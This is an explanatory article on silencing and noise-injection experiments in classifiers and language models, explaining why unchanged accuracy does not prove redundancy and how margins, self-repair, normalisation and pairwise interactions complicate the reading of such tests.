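# Telling functional redundancy from brittleness when a classifier's hidden units are silenced or given noise

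## What happens when units in a classifier are silenced or given noise?

Researchers deliberately damage a trained neural network to find out what its parts do. They silence some of its internal units by switching them off, or inject noise by adding random values to them, and then count how many answers are still right. Each result has several possible causes, and a single network can be both redundant and brittle, so it can be wrong to take an unchanged count as a sign of redundancy or a fall as a sign of brittleness, as people often do.

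Most of these experiments use classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. This is usually the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

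The hidden layers are the layers between the input and the final scores. In a fully connected network, a hidden unit is one neuron. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and researchers usually treat the whole output of one filter, called its feature map, as one unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) do this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

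The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The margin is the lead of the correct class's score over its strongest rival. While the margin is above zero the answer is right, and when it falls below zero the label flips. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly. (On large image collections researchers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class has one of the five highest scores.)

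Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", the next-highest class, a margin of 1.1. One unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of 2 on this photograph, with a weight of 0.9 towards "cat" and 0.2 towards "dog", so it adds 1.8 to the first score and 0.4 to the second. Silencing the unit by setting its activation to zero lowers the scores to 2.3 and 2.6. The margin is now −0.3, and the network misclassifies the photograph as "dog". On a second cat photograph with the same original scores, the unit's activation is only 1. Silencing it leaves scores of 3.2 and 2.8, a margin of 0.4, and the classification is still correct. Accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, so a unit can lose its whole contribution without any change in accuracy.

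### A silencing run

Silencing a unit means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Researchers also call this ablation, a term Allen Newell borrowed from biology for a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

The smallest network that Morcos and colleagues damaged was fully connected, with two hidden layers, and they had trained it on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their procedure went as follows:

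1. They put the hidden units in a random order.
2. They chose a replacement value, the number that a silenced unit puts out whatever the input. They used zero. A unit's average activation is another common choice, and the choice affects the result.
3. They clamped the first units in the order to zero, left every weight alone, ran the images through the network and recorded the accuracy.
4. They clamped more units, with the earlier ones still off, and measured again, until no working unit was left.
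5. They repeated all of this with other random orders, ten in total, since any one order might happen to begin with the units that matter most.

Some researchers silence several units at the same time, which is called joint silencing. Others silence one unit, measure the effect, and restore the unit before moving on to the next. This measures each unit's effect separately, but it doesn't test the network with more than one unit silenced.

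Most experiments measure accuracy on images held back from training. Morcos and colleagues used the training images for this comparison because they had trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which no network could predict for new images.

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, silenced units differently, by setting every weight and bias leading into a unit to zero. The unit's weighted sum is then zero for any input, and its activation is also zero if it uses a ReLU.

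### A noise run

Noise injection adds random values to a unit's signal without removing the signal. Morcos and colleagues added noise to every unit, drawing the values from a normal distribution centred on zero. They widened the distribution in steps, measured accuracy at each width, and repeated the series ten times.

They also scaled the noise to each unit, in proportion to how much that unit's activation varied over the training set. Without such scaling, the same amount of noise would swamp a unit whose activation ranges from 0 to 1 and barely affect one that ranges from 0 to 100. The scale on which a researcher states the amount of perturbation, or dose, matters a good deal when comparing two models.

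Silencing shows how much a network depends on particular units. Morcos and colleagues also tested adding noise to all units at once, because this pushes a layer's activity in random directions, each a mixture of many units.

Noise can also be added to the weights. Cheney and colleagues changed every weight leading into a layer by a random amount, and measured the size of the changes as a multiple of the spread of that layer's weights. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, drew the changes uniformly from between −a and a, and increased a. Changing a weight alters the next unit's sum by the size of the change times the activation arriving through that weight. The change therefore has no effect on inputs for which that activation is zero, whereas noise added directly to an activation is present for every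 input.

Noise on the input differs from noise in the units because it alters the image and leaves the network intact. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) covers faults in a network's parameters and wiring, and explicitly excludes noisy or partial input data. The two are easy to confuse when both occur in one experiment. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with noise in a hidden layer but tests them on manipulated images. Its results therefore concern tolerance of altered images and don't show how well the same networks would survive the loss of units.

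### The damage curve

A damage curve plots accuracy against the share of silenced units or the strength of the noise. It starts at the accuracy of the undamaged network. Cheney and colleagues damaged AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, one layer at a time, and their curves start at a top-5 accuracy of 0.791.

Accuracy falls to chance, the floor of the curve, when a layer passes on no information about the image. AlexNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so five random guesses include the right one with a probability of 0.005. Chance accuracy is higher when there are fewer classes. Jankowski and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes apart, where guessing gives about 0.5. A network with an accuracy of 0.55 would be almost useless on that task but fairly good on a hard problem with many classes.

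Retention corrects for this by dividing accuracy above chance after the damage by accuracy above chance before it. When Cheney and colleagues removed half of the connections into any one of AlexNet's top three convolutional layers, accuracy stayed at 0.708 or higher, compared with 0.791 before the damage. Chance accuracy was 0.005, so retention was at least (0.708 − 0.005) / (0.791 − 0.005), or about 0.89.

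Many curves have a shoulder, a flat stretch before the fall. *Dynamical Alignment* (2025) reports one for a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The experiment deleted each pulse in the hidden layers with a probability that rose from 0 to 0.8. In one of the network's two operating modes, accuracy held steady up to a threshold and was still fairly high with 40% of the pulses gone. A shoulder shows that the network tolerates this amount of this kind of damage on these inputs, but not why it does. Spare copies would produce a shoulder, and so would wide margins that shrink without reaching zero.

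The shape of the accuracy curve also depends on how the damage is spread. When Cheney and colleagues removed whole units from the second to fifth convolutional layers of AlexNet, accuracy fell almost in a straight line, and a linear fit accounted for 96% of the variation. When they removed the same number of connections at random across all the units of a layer, a linear fit accounted for only 55%, because accuracy stayed high for longer and then fell more steeply. Testing only scattered damage would therefore make these layers seem much more robust to the loss of whole units than they are.

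### Redundant, dispensable, brittle

A unit is functionally redundant if what it contributes is also available from other units, so the network could do the job without it. Those other units may include an exact copy, or they may be quite different units that together supply the same thing. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower, computable definition, in which a unit is redundant if a weighted sum of other units in its layer reproduces its activations across a dataset.

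A unit is dispensable if silencing it barely changes the output, for whatever reason. Casper and colleagues call such units prunable. They test for them by counting the images for which the network gives the same label after silencing, whether or not that label is correct. This is stricter than comparing accuracy before and after, since a network can lose some correct answers and gain others while its accuracy stays the same.

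Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy from a small, stated perturbation. Calling a network brittle is incomplete without naming the perturbation, because the network may tolerate one kind of damage but fail under another.

Redundancy concerns where a network carries a function, and brittleness concerns how a particular kind of damage affects accuracy, so a network can be both redundant and brittle. Casper and colleagues construct an example. They start with a unit that feeds a class score with a weight of 1, then duplicate it and give the two copies weights of 50.5 and −49.5. The weights still add up to 1, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The copies are perfectly redundant, because they hold the same information and a single copy with a weight of 1 would do the same job. But silencing only the second copy makes the unit's contribution to the score 50.5 times what it was,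 which wrecks the output.

That network was built artificially to prove that the combination is possible. Morcos and colleagues saw something less extreme in trained networks. They used dropout, which silences a random fraction of units at each training step, with fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In networks trained on shuffled digit labels, accuracy barely changed until the share of silenced units reached the fraction used in training, and it began to drop soon after. They explain this by proposing that dropout encourages just enough copies of each piece of information to survive that fraction and no more. The accuracy curves fit this explanation but can't on their own show that the copies exist. If the copies do exist, the network is redundant but still brittle when slightly more units are silenced than in training.

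### Where the tests come from

Silencing a classifier's hidden units or giving them noise follows the logic of lesion studies in neuroscience. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments to damage at specific places in the brain. In the twentieth, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who had great difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. As *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) explains, if damage to a region causes a deficit in a function, researchers infer that the region plays a crucial role in that function in the intact brain. The idea of redundancy also dates to the nineteenth century, when some researchers held that any piece of brain tissue had a near duplicate, usually in the other hemisphere, which took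 over after an injury.

Genon and colleagues also list reasons for caution. The patient may have had other impairments before the injury, and the brain adapts afterwards. Different neural systems can also produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy, so there may be no single region that a task strictly requires. An artificial network with fixed weights avoids the first two problems, because the experimenter can compare the damaged network with the intact one and nothing adapts. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, add that researchers can delete artificial neurons with a precision that neuroscientists cannot match. Degeneracy remains a problem in artificial networks as well as in brains.

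Work on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, also led researchers to silence units. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this exactly requires a pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated relevance from a derivative and removed the least relevant units. They were somewhat surprised that a network often still met its performance target after losing a hidden unit, with no further training. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed single weights and hoped for better generalization and faster learning as well as a smaller network. The reason a removal is harmless matters little for pruning, but it determines whether the network can be called redundant.

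Engineers who run networks on physical chips have a third motive, since chips fail. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) simulates a crashed node by silencing it, setting its output to zero, and then measures test accuracy. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023) reviews 220 articles in this field. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* describes a fault-tolerant system as one that continues to perform to specification when components fail. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual decline without abrupt collapse. If a network's accuracy stays nearly level over a wide range of damage and then drops suddenly, the network is fault-tolerant up to the drop but does not degrade gracefully.

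Researchers now use these tests to support different claims. Morcos and colleagues use them to predict generalization. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 96 different settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under a network's silencing curve and its test accuracy. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) infers that large language models are divided into modules because accuracy drops more when the silenced neurons belong to the domain being tested. The most common conclusion is redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses silencing experiments in Geneformer, a model of single cells, to argue that redundancy is a fundamental design principle. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes a network's tolerance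 of silencing to several units representing the same features, and also reports that some units were unimportant.

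## If accuracy holds after a unit is silenced, is the network redundant?

The network is not necessarily redundant. Accuracy can hold for at least five reasons, only some of which involve redundancy. Telling them apart takes a further measurement on the same network, because the accuracy figure is the same in every case.

| Why accuracy held | What to measure | Sign that this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
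| The unit was inactive, or later layers ignored its output | The unit's activation on each input, and all class scores before and after silencing | The activation is almost always zero, or it varies but the scores don't move |
| Other units carry the same signal | How well a weighted sum of other units reproduces the activation | Close reproduction, and a loss once the copies are silent too |
| Later layers compensated | What each later layer adds to the correct class's score, with and without the unit | Later contributions change in a way that offsets the loss |
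| The margin shrank but stayed above zero | The margin on each input | Smaller margins with the same labels |
| The loss fell on one class | Accuracy for each class separately | A large fall in a few classes and little change elsewhere |

A unit can be dispensable for several reasons at once. In the simplest case, it stays at zero on every test image, so silencing it changes nothing. This is not evidence that another unit duplicates its function. The unit may still matter for kinds of images missing from the test set. Casper and colleagues list rare activation, small outgoing weights and later layers that discard the unit's activity among the simple causes of dispensability.

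Wide networks often contain near-copies of units. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) summarises work by Doimo and colleagues, who found groups of nearly identical neurons in wide networks. It also cites Nanda and colleagues, who kept only a random sample of a layer's neurons and lost little accuracy on downstream tasks. But finding a near-copy of a silenced unit doesn't show why accuracy held, because the network may not use the copy.

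### Why redundant and dispensable are different properties

Casper and colleagues prove this by construction. They start with a narrow network, build one twice as wide that computes exactly the same function, and show that the extra units can be redundant, dispensable or both.

The idea works with a single unit. Suppose that its activation u can be positive or negative, that its output weight is 1, and that the network picks class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The score is then simply u. Now add a second unit and choose the two output weights so that the score stays the same:

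| Second unit | Output weights | Score, intact | Score, first unit silenced | Score, second unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, ignored | 1 and 0 | u | 0 | u |
| Unrelated signal, ignored | 1 and 0 | u | 0 | u |
| Exact copy, cancelling | 5 and −4 | u | −4u | 5u |
| Exact copy, sharing | 0.5 and 0.5 | u | 0.5u | 0.5u |

The ignored copy and the ignored unrelated signal give identical scores in every column. You couldn't distinguish these two networks with any silencing experiment, although only one contains a perfect duplicate. In both, the second unit is dispensable because its weight is zero. The first unit is needed in both, even when the second is an exact copy of it, because nothing downstream uses the copy.

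The cancelling pair is a smaller version of the earlier example with weights of 50.5 and −49.5, a construction that Casper and colleagues call weight balancing. If u is 2, the two units contribute 10 and −8, so the score is 2 and the network picks A. Silencing the first unit leaves −8, and the network picks B. Since −4u always has the opposite sign to u, this reverses every decision, and a network that was always right is now always wrong. Silencing the second unit instead leaves 10. For every input, the score is now five times too large but has the correct sign, so no decision changes.

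Silencing one of the two identical units would suggest that the network depends on it completely, while silencing the other would suggest that it does nothing. The general recipe replaces an output weight θ with ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where θ is 1 and b is 9 in this example. With several classes and a large enough b, silencing either copy does damage. Noise that differs between the two copies would also do disproportionate harm, because the large weights amplify it.

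The sharing pair is closest to what people usually mean by redundancy. Silencing either unit halves the score but changes no label. In a larger network, where other units push the score towards the wrong class, the remaining half might not be enough to keep the label correct.

For Casper and colleagues, redundancy means that a narrower network could do the same job with adjusted weights. Silencing a unit doesn't adjust the weights, so it tests what the network does with its present ones.

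### How both properties change with width

Casper and colleagues then measured the two properties in trained networks. They multiplied the number of units per layer by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 and trained a separate network at each width. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and Inception-v3, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes; AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer on synthetic data. Their hardware couldn't train the widest versions of Inception-v3, so they also trained versions in which only one layer's width varied. Accuracy on new images held steady or improved as the networks widened.

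To measure dispensability, they silenced random sets of units of increasing size and estimated how many they could silence before 20% of the test labels changed. They did this three times for each network and kept the largest estimate.

To measure redundancy, they recorded each layer's activations across the test set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units that capture the most variation. They counted how many sums were needed to capture 95% of the variation, then subtracted that count from the number of units in the layer to get the number of redundant units. If 30 sums were enough for a layer of 100 units, for example, 70 units would count as redundant.

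The two counts are based on different units in convolutional networks. Dispensability was counted per position in a feature map, and redundancy per whole map. The growth rates are therefore more informative than the totals. The redundancy measure also leaves out 5% of the variation, which could still determine some labels.

Casper and colleagues report growth as a gain, the average factor by which the number of dispensable or redundant units rises when a network's width doubles. A gain of 2 means that these units remain a constant share of the network. On ImageNet, the gain was 3.15 to 3.86 for dispensable units and 1.79 to 2.20 for redundant units. At a gain of 3.15, the four doublings from quarter width to four times width would multiply the number of dispensable units by about 98 and the total number of units by 16. Tolerance of silencing grew much faster than linear redundancy within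 layers, which suggests that copies weren't the main source of the extra tolerance.

The order was less clear on CIFAR-10. Across AlexNet and ResNet56, trained with either correct or random labels, the gain ranged from 1.97 to 2.69 for dispensable units and from 2.21 to 2.59 for redundant ones. The numbers of both kinds of unit grew even in networks that had only memorized random labels, so having many of them doesn't show that a network generalizes well. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation made modest differences.

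Initialisation, the choice of random weights from which training starts, made a larger difference. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 that were identical except for width and initialisation. With Glorot initialisation, which gives the starting weights a small spread, wider networks tolerated much more random silencing, but the correlations between units rose only slightly. With He initialisation, which uses a larger spread, tolerance rose far less and the correlations rose much more. Both sets of networks kept their test accuracy as they widened. Much of the extra width in the He networks therefore added redundancy that a silencing test would largely have missed.

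### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Suppose a network classifies three photographs correctly, with margins of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.9, and silencing a unit lowers each margin by 0.8, to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Accuracy is still 100%, but the network has lost more than half of its total margin, and a second loss of the same size would flip two of the three labels. The unit contributed to every answer, and nothing has replaced that contribution.

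The remedy is to record the scores as well as the labels, though the choice of score matters. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, recorded both for MambaVision, an image classifier that uses attention and Mamba to mix information across the image. They replaced the output of one mixing block at a time with its average and tested the network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A block is much larger than a single unit, yet accuracy in the smallest model fell by only 0.34 percentage points on average.

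The probability that the network gave to the correct class didn't always move with accuracy. Replacing one attention block in the last stage lowered accuracy but raised that probability on average. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes how confident the network looks but not the ranks, so rank helps to distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the order of the classes. The correct class stays in first place as long as the image is classified correctly, so detecting a shrinking margin on such an image requires measuring the margin itself, preferably divided by the spread of the scores so that a change of scale isn't mistaken for a gain or a loss.

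Overall accuracy can also hide large losses in a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced single feature maps in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. One feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%.

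The average barely moves because each of the 365 Places classes has the same number of validation images, so a fall of 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues found a fall of this size in the waterfall class when they silenced a map that responded to waterfalls. Across the three AlexNet layers plotted for Places, silencing any single map lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. Yet for more than half of the maps in the last convolutional layer, silencing the map alone lowered accuracy in at least one class by over 10%. Some classes also improved slightly, which offset part of these losses in the average.

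Picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large falls in accuracy by chance, particularly with only 200 validation images per class. To help control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, silenced one rotated coordinate, and rotated back. This removes a random mixture of many maps. They then picked the worst class in the same way. The worst-class falls were smaller than for the original maps, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

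Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with dropout applied to whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer. Silencing a map in that layer then reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less, which they interpret as class information spreading across many maps. Overall accuracy can thus hold steady whether losing one map does a little damage to many classes or ruins the recognition of one, such as bedrooms.

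Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity, its tendency to respond to one class more than others, poorly predicted how much overall accuracy would fall without it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this, but found that selectivity was a good predictor of the fall in accuracy for the worst-affected class. Silencing a highly selective unit can therefore hurt accuracy on the class it responds to most while barely changing overall accuracy.

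### Compensation by later layers

Silencing a unit doesn't change the network's weights, but it changes the inputs to later layers, which may then produce different outputs. If those outputs make up for the loss, the final score will barely change. Researchers call this self-repair, and most of the evidence for it comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text.

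These models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total, and the scores are computed from the final total. This lets us separate a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a score while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the component is replaced and the later layers respond. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the later layers have made up the other 0.3.

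McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both quantities in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a person played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier in the text, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late fully connected layers, which had been lowering the favoured answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

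The earlier suggestion that dropout trains networks to cope with missing parts can't be the whole explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues tested was trained without dropout.

A toy model from the same paper shows why self-repair implies redundancy but erasure doesn't. One component outputs x, which is normally 3, and a later component adds a response to it. In the self-repair version, the later component adds 0 when x is present and 3 when it is missing, so the output is always 3. In the erasure version, it always adds −x, so the output is always 0. Silencing the first component therefore doesn't change the output in either version. With self-repair, this is because a backup takes over the component's function, whereas with erasure there is no backup and the component had no net effect to begin with.

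Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the individual heads that make up an attention layer, and used ordinary text rather than only factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of language model, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after they replaced a head that had been raising it.

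Part of this self-repair has been traced to single neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Measured against the head's direct effect, 70% of the loss has been repaired, though no component has taken over the head's job.

Some heads do look like real backups. Earlier work on a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right name had found main heads that supplied the name and backup heads that did so only when the main heads were disabled. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backup heads supplied the name too. This is better evidence of redundancy than a restored score alone, because it shows that the backups can do the same job.

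Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the deleted signal. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the answer. They weakened this signal in steps, through neutral, until it had the value it would take for the opposite answer. If a backup switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. But the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components followed roughly straight lines, and 52 of these opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. Deleting the signal would therefore remove their opposition too, without any backup switching on.

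Opposition between layers seems to be common even in undamaged language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, but Ahmad and colleagues found opposing heads in it, so the pattern can't account for every case.

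### A change of scale is not compensation

Part of the recovery in language models comes from layer normalisation, not from later heads or neurons responding to the change. Before computing the scores, these models divide the running total by a number proportional to its size. Replacing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

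Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a score when a head in the last layer is replaced. If S is the divisor before and S′ the divisor after, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head's contribution changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

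Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the running total as removing a head often does.

This final change of scale matters much less for a classifier's accuracy than for a single score, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order. Suppose a rival class in the example had a score of 14.9, and the head contributed nothing to it. Removing the head would leave 14.5 against 14.9 without the change of scale, and 14.79 against about 15.20 with it, so the label would flip either way. Final normalisation therefore can't by itself explain why labels stayed the same, unless the output layer also adds a bias, which isn't enlarged. Normalisation earlier in the network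 can still affect labels, since later layers then work on the enlarged signal.

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the divisor at its original value during the test. Any recovery that then disappears was due to scale. Many convolutional classifiers instead use batch normalisation, which at test time divides by constants stored during training, so its divisor doesn't change when a unit is silenced.

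### Does self-repair happen in image classifiers?

The evidence here is thinner and less direct. Kousar and Zia found that replacing all six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, nearly seven times the sum of the losses from replacing each block alone. Replacing all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the corresponding sum. These results would be expected if the remaining blocks compensated when only one was replaced.

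Shrinking margins could produce the same pattern without any compensation, since the first few losses use up the margin and later ones flip the labels. Kousar and Zia's control partly rules this out. They disturbed the same blocks by the same amounts but shuffled the disturbance across channels, so that it no longer matched what each block had computed. The combined damage was 2.5 times the sum of the individual damages for attention blocks and 1.6 times for Mamba blocks, even when they shuffled all blocks in a stage identically to preserve their alignment. The larger excess in the real test therefore depends on what the blocks compute. This doesn't establish whether another block changed its output to compensate or several blocks already supplied the same information.

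The language-model results may not fully apply to image classifiers. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in language models opposed one another, but they cite work on vision transformers in which layers tended to reinforce one another. McGrath and colleagues cite experiments by Veit and colleagues (2016) on residual image classifiers, which, like the language models, add each layer's output to a running total. Those classifiers behaved like collections of shallower networks, and their layers often didn't depend on one another. If later layers never relied on the missing one, accuracy can hold without anything compensating.

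Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines transformers that make predictions from tables of data, and reports cases where skipping a layer caused a large immediate drop in performance that later layers then reversed. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically didn't recover when the skipped layer was an early one. The same kind of layer-by-layer record would be the most direct test for self-repair in an image classifier, because it would show whether the correct class's score dropped at the damaged layer and later recovered, or never dropped.

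## What does silencing several units at once reveal?

Silencing two units together can reveal a backup that silencing either one alone would miss. If each unit can do the other's job, accuracy barely changes until both are off. To detect this, researchers compare the drop in accuracy from silencing both units with the drops from silencing each one alone. The difference is the interaction of the two units:

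interaction = joint drop − (first unit's drop + second unit's drop)

Here are four invented pairs, with all drops in percentage points:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | 1 | 1 | 40 | +38 |
| Unrelated units | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Links in one chain | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Opposing units | 40 | 40 | 0 | −80 |

In a chain, one unit passes a signal to the other, and the network needs the second unit's output. Silencing either unit stops the signal, so silencing both does no further harm. Opposing units push the same score up and down by equal amounts, so silencing one causes errors, but silencing the other as well restores accuracy. The joint drop is 40 points in each of the first three rows, so it can't distinguish those cases without the single drops.

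### What else can produce these numbers

As in the MambaVision experiment, shrinking margins could produce a positive interaction without any backup. Suppose a photograph has a margin of 1.4 and two units each contribute 0.8 to it. Silencing either unit leaves a margin of 0.6 and the right label, but silencing both leaves −0.2 and the wrong label. If most photographs were like this, accuracy would show a large positive interaction, although neither unit changes its behavior when the other is silenced. The margin falls by 0.8 when either unit is silenced and by 1.6 when both are, so its interaction is zero. If one unit had compensated for the other, silencing a single unit would have reduced the margin by less, and the interaction would have been positive in the margin too.

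A zero interaction in the margin doesn't rule out copies, though. The copies described earlier, which split the score equally, would also give zero, because silencing each one removes half of the score.

A negative interaction can occur because accuracy has fallen to chance. A network with 90% accuracy on a two-class task can lose only about 40 points before it reaches chance. If silencing either of two unrelated units lowers accuracy by 40 points, silencing both would also lower it by 40, and the units would look as if they belonged to the same pathway.

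Two units can back each other up on some images even when their interaction is zero. Suppose that for 50 of 100 images either unit is enough for the right label, and for the other 50 the network needs both. Silencing either unit alone causes 50 errors and silencing both causes 100, so the interaction is zero. Only image-by-image results would show that the units are backups for half the images and are both needed for the rest. Testing pairs would also miss the redundancy among three copies of a unit, because the third copy is enough for the right label when any two are silenced.

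### Why the same pattern has opposite names

Researchers don't agree on what to call these patterns. In work cited by Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Meyes and colleagues found that silencing a pair of neurons in a digit classifier often did more damage than the two single losses combined, and took this as a sign of redundancy. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, searched simulated fly nervous systems for the neurons needed for tasks such as walking. They call neurons that show the same pattern "synergistic", meaning that they are individually dispensable but jointly required.

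*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* uses "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. Its units are features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from a layer of Geneformer. The experiment set groups of features to zero and measured the change in features of a later layer. Silencing two related features together had about 74% of the summed effect of silencing each alone, and silencing three together had about 59%. Of roughly 5,000 effects measured for groups of three, 94.1% were less than additive and 0.14% were more.

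If each of two features has an effect of 1 alone, a joint effect of 1.48 is an interaction of −0.52, which is nearer to the chain than to the backups. A full backup would have hidden the loss of a single feature, but setting a single feature to zero in the layer the study mapped had, on average, 343 substantial effects on later features.

The study's explanation is that features from the same biological pathway carry overlapping information. However, one group of three mixed two pathways, and its figure of 56% was about as low as the 59% average for single-pathway groups. One group is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cause may be more general, such as later features being unable to fall below zero. The experiment measured internal effects rather than accuracy, so it can't show that the model would still perform its task without the silenced features.

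The two uses of "redundancy" probably come from two ways of counting. You can start with both units silent and measure how many points each restores alone, or start with the intact network and measure how many points are lost when each is silenced. In the backup pair, either unit alone restores 39 of the 40 points. Their separate contributions add up to 78, which exceeds their joint contribution of 40 by 38, the same interaction found by silencing. In the chain, neither unit restores anything alone, so the separate contributions minus the joint contribution is 0 − 40 = −40.

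The match holds for every pair. Let a and b be the points that each unit restores alone, and t the points that both restore together. Silencing only the first unit removes t − b points, silencing only the second removes t − a, and silencing both removes t. The interaction is therefore t − (t − b) − (t − a) = a + b − t.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe a standard measure of redundancy with the same form. It sums the information each part carries about the output, then subtracts the information the parts carry together. When parts are redundant, their separate contributions therefore add up to more than their joint contribution, but the losses from silencing each one alone add up to less than the loss from silencing them all. Showing that units back each other up thus requires small single losses and a much larger joint loss. Paclet and Duprat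 also warn that redundancy and synergy can cancel in this measure, as in the example with 100 images.

### Copies, and different parts that do the same job

A positive interaction doesn't show whether two units are alike. Many biologists use "redundancy" only for identical parts with identical functions, and "degeneracy" for different parts whose functions partly overlap. *Degeneracy* gives the pacemaker cells that generate a jellyfish's swimming rhythm as an example of redundancy. According to *Networked buffering*, some writers call degeneracy "functional redundancy" or "partial redundancy".

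Redundant parts are identical, so they succeed and fail together when conditions change, while degenerate parts do the same job but differ in structure, so they may not. Paclet and Duprat cite an experiment on two circuits in the crab's stomach that behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently under another. They conclude that observing a system in a single context can't distinguish redundancy from degeneracy.

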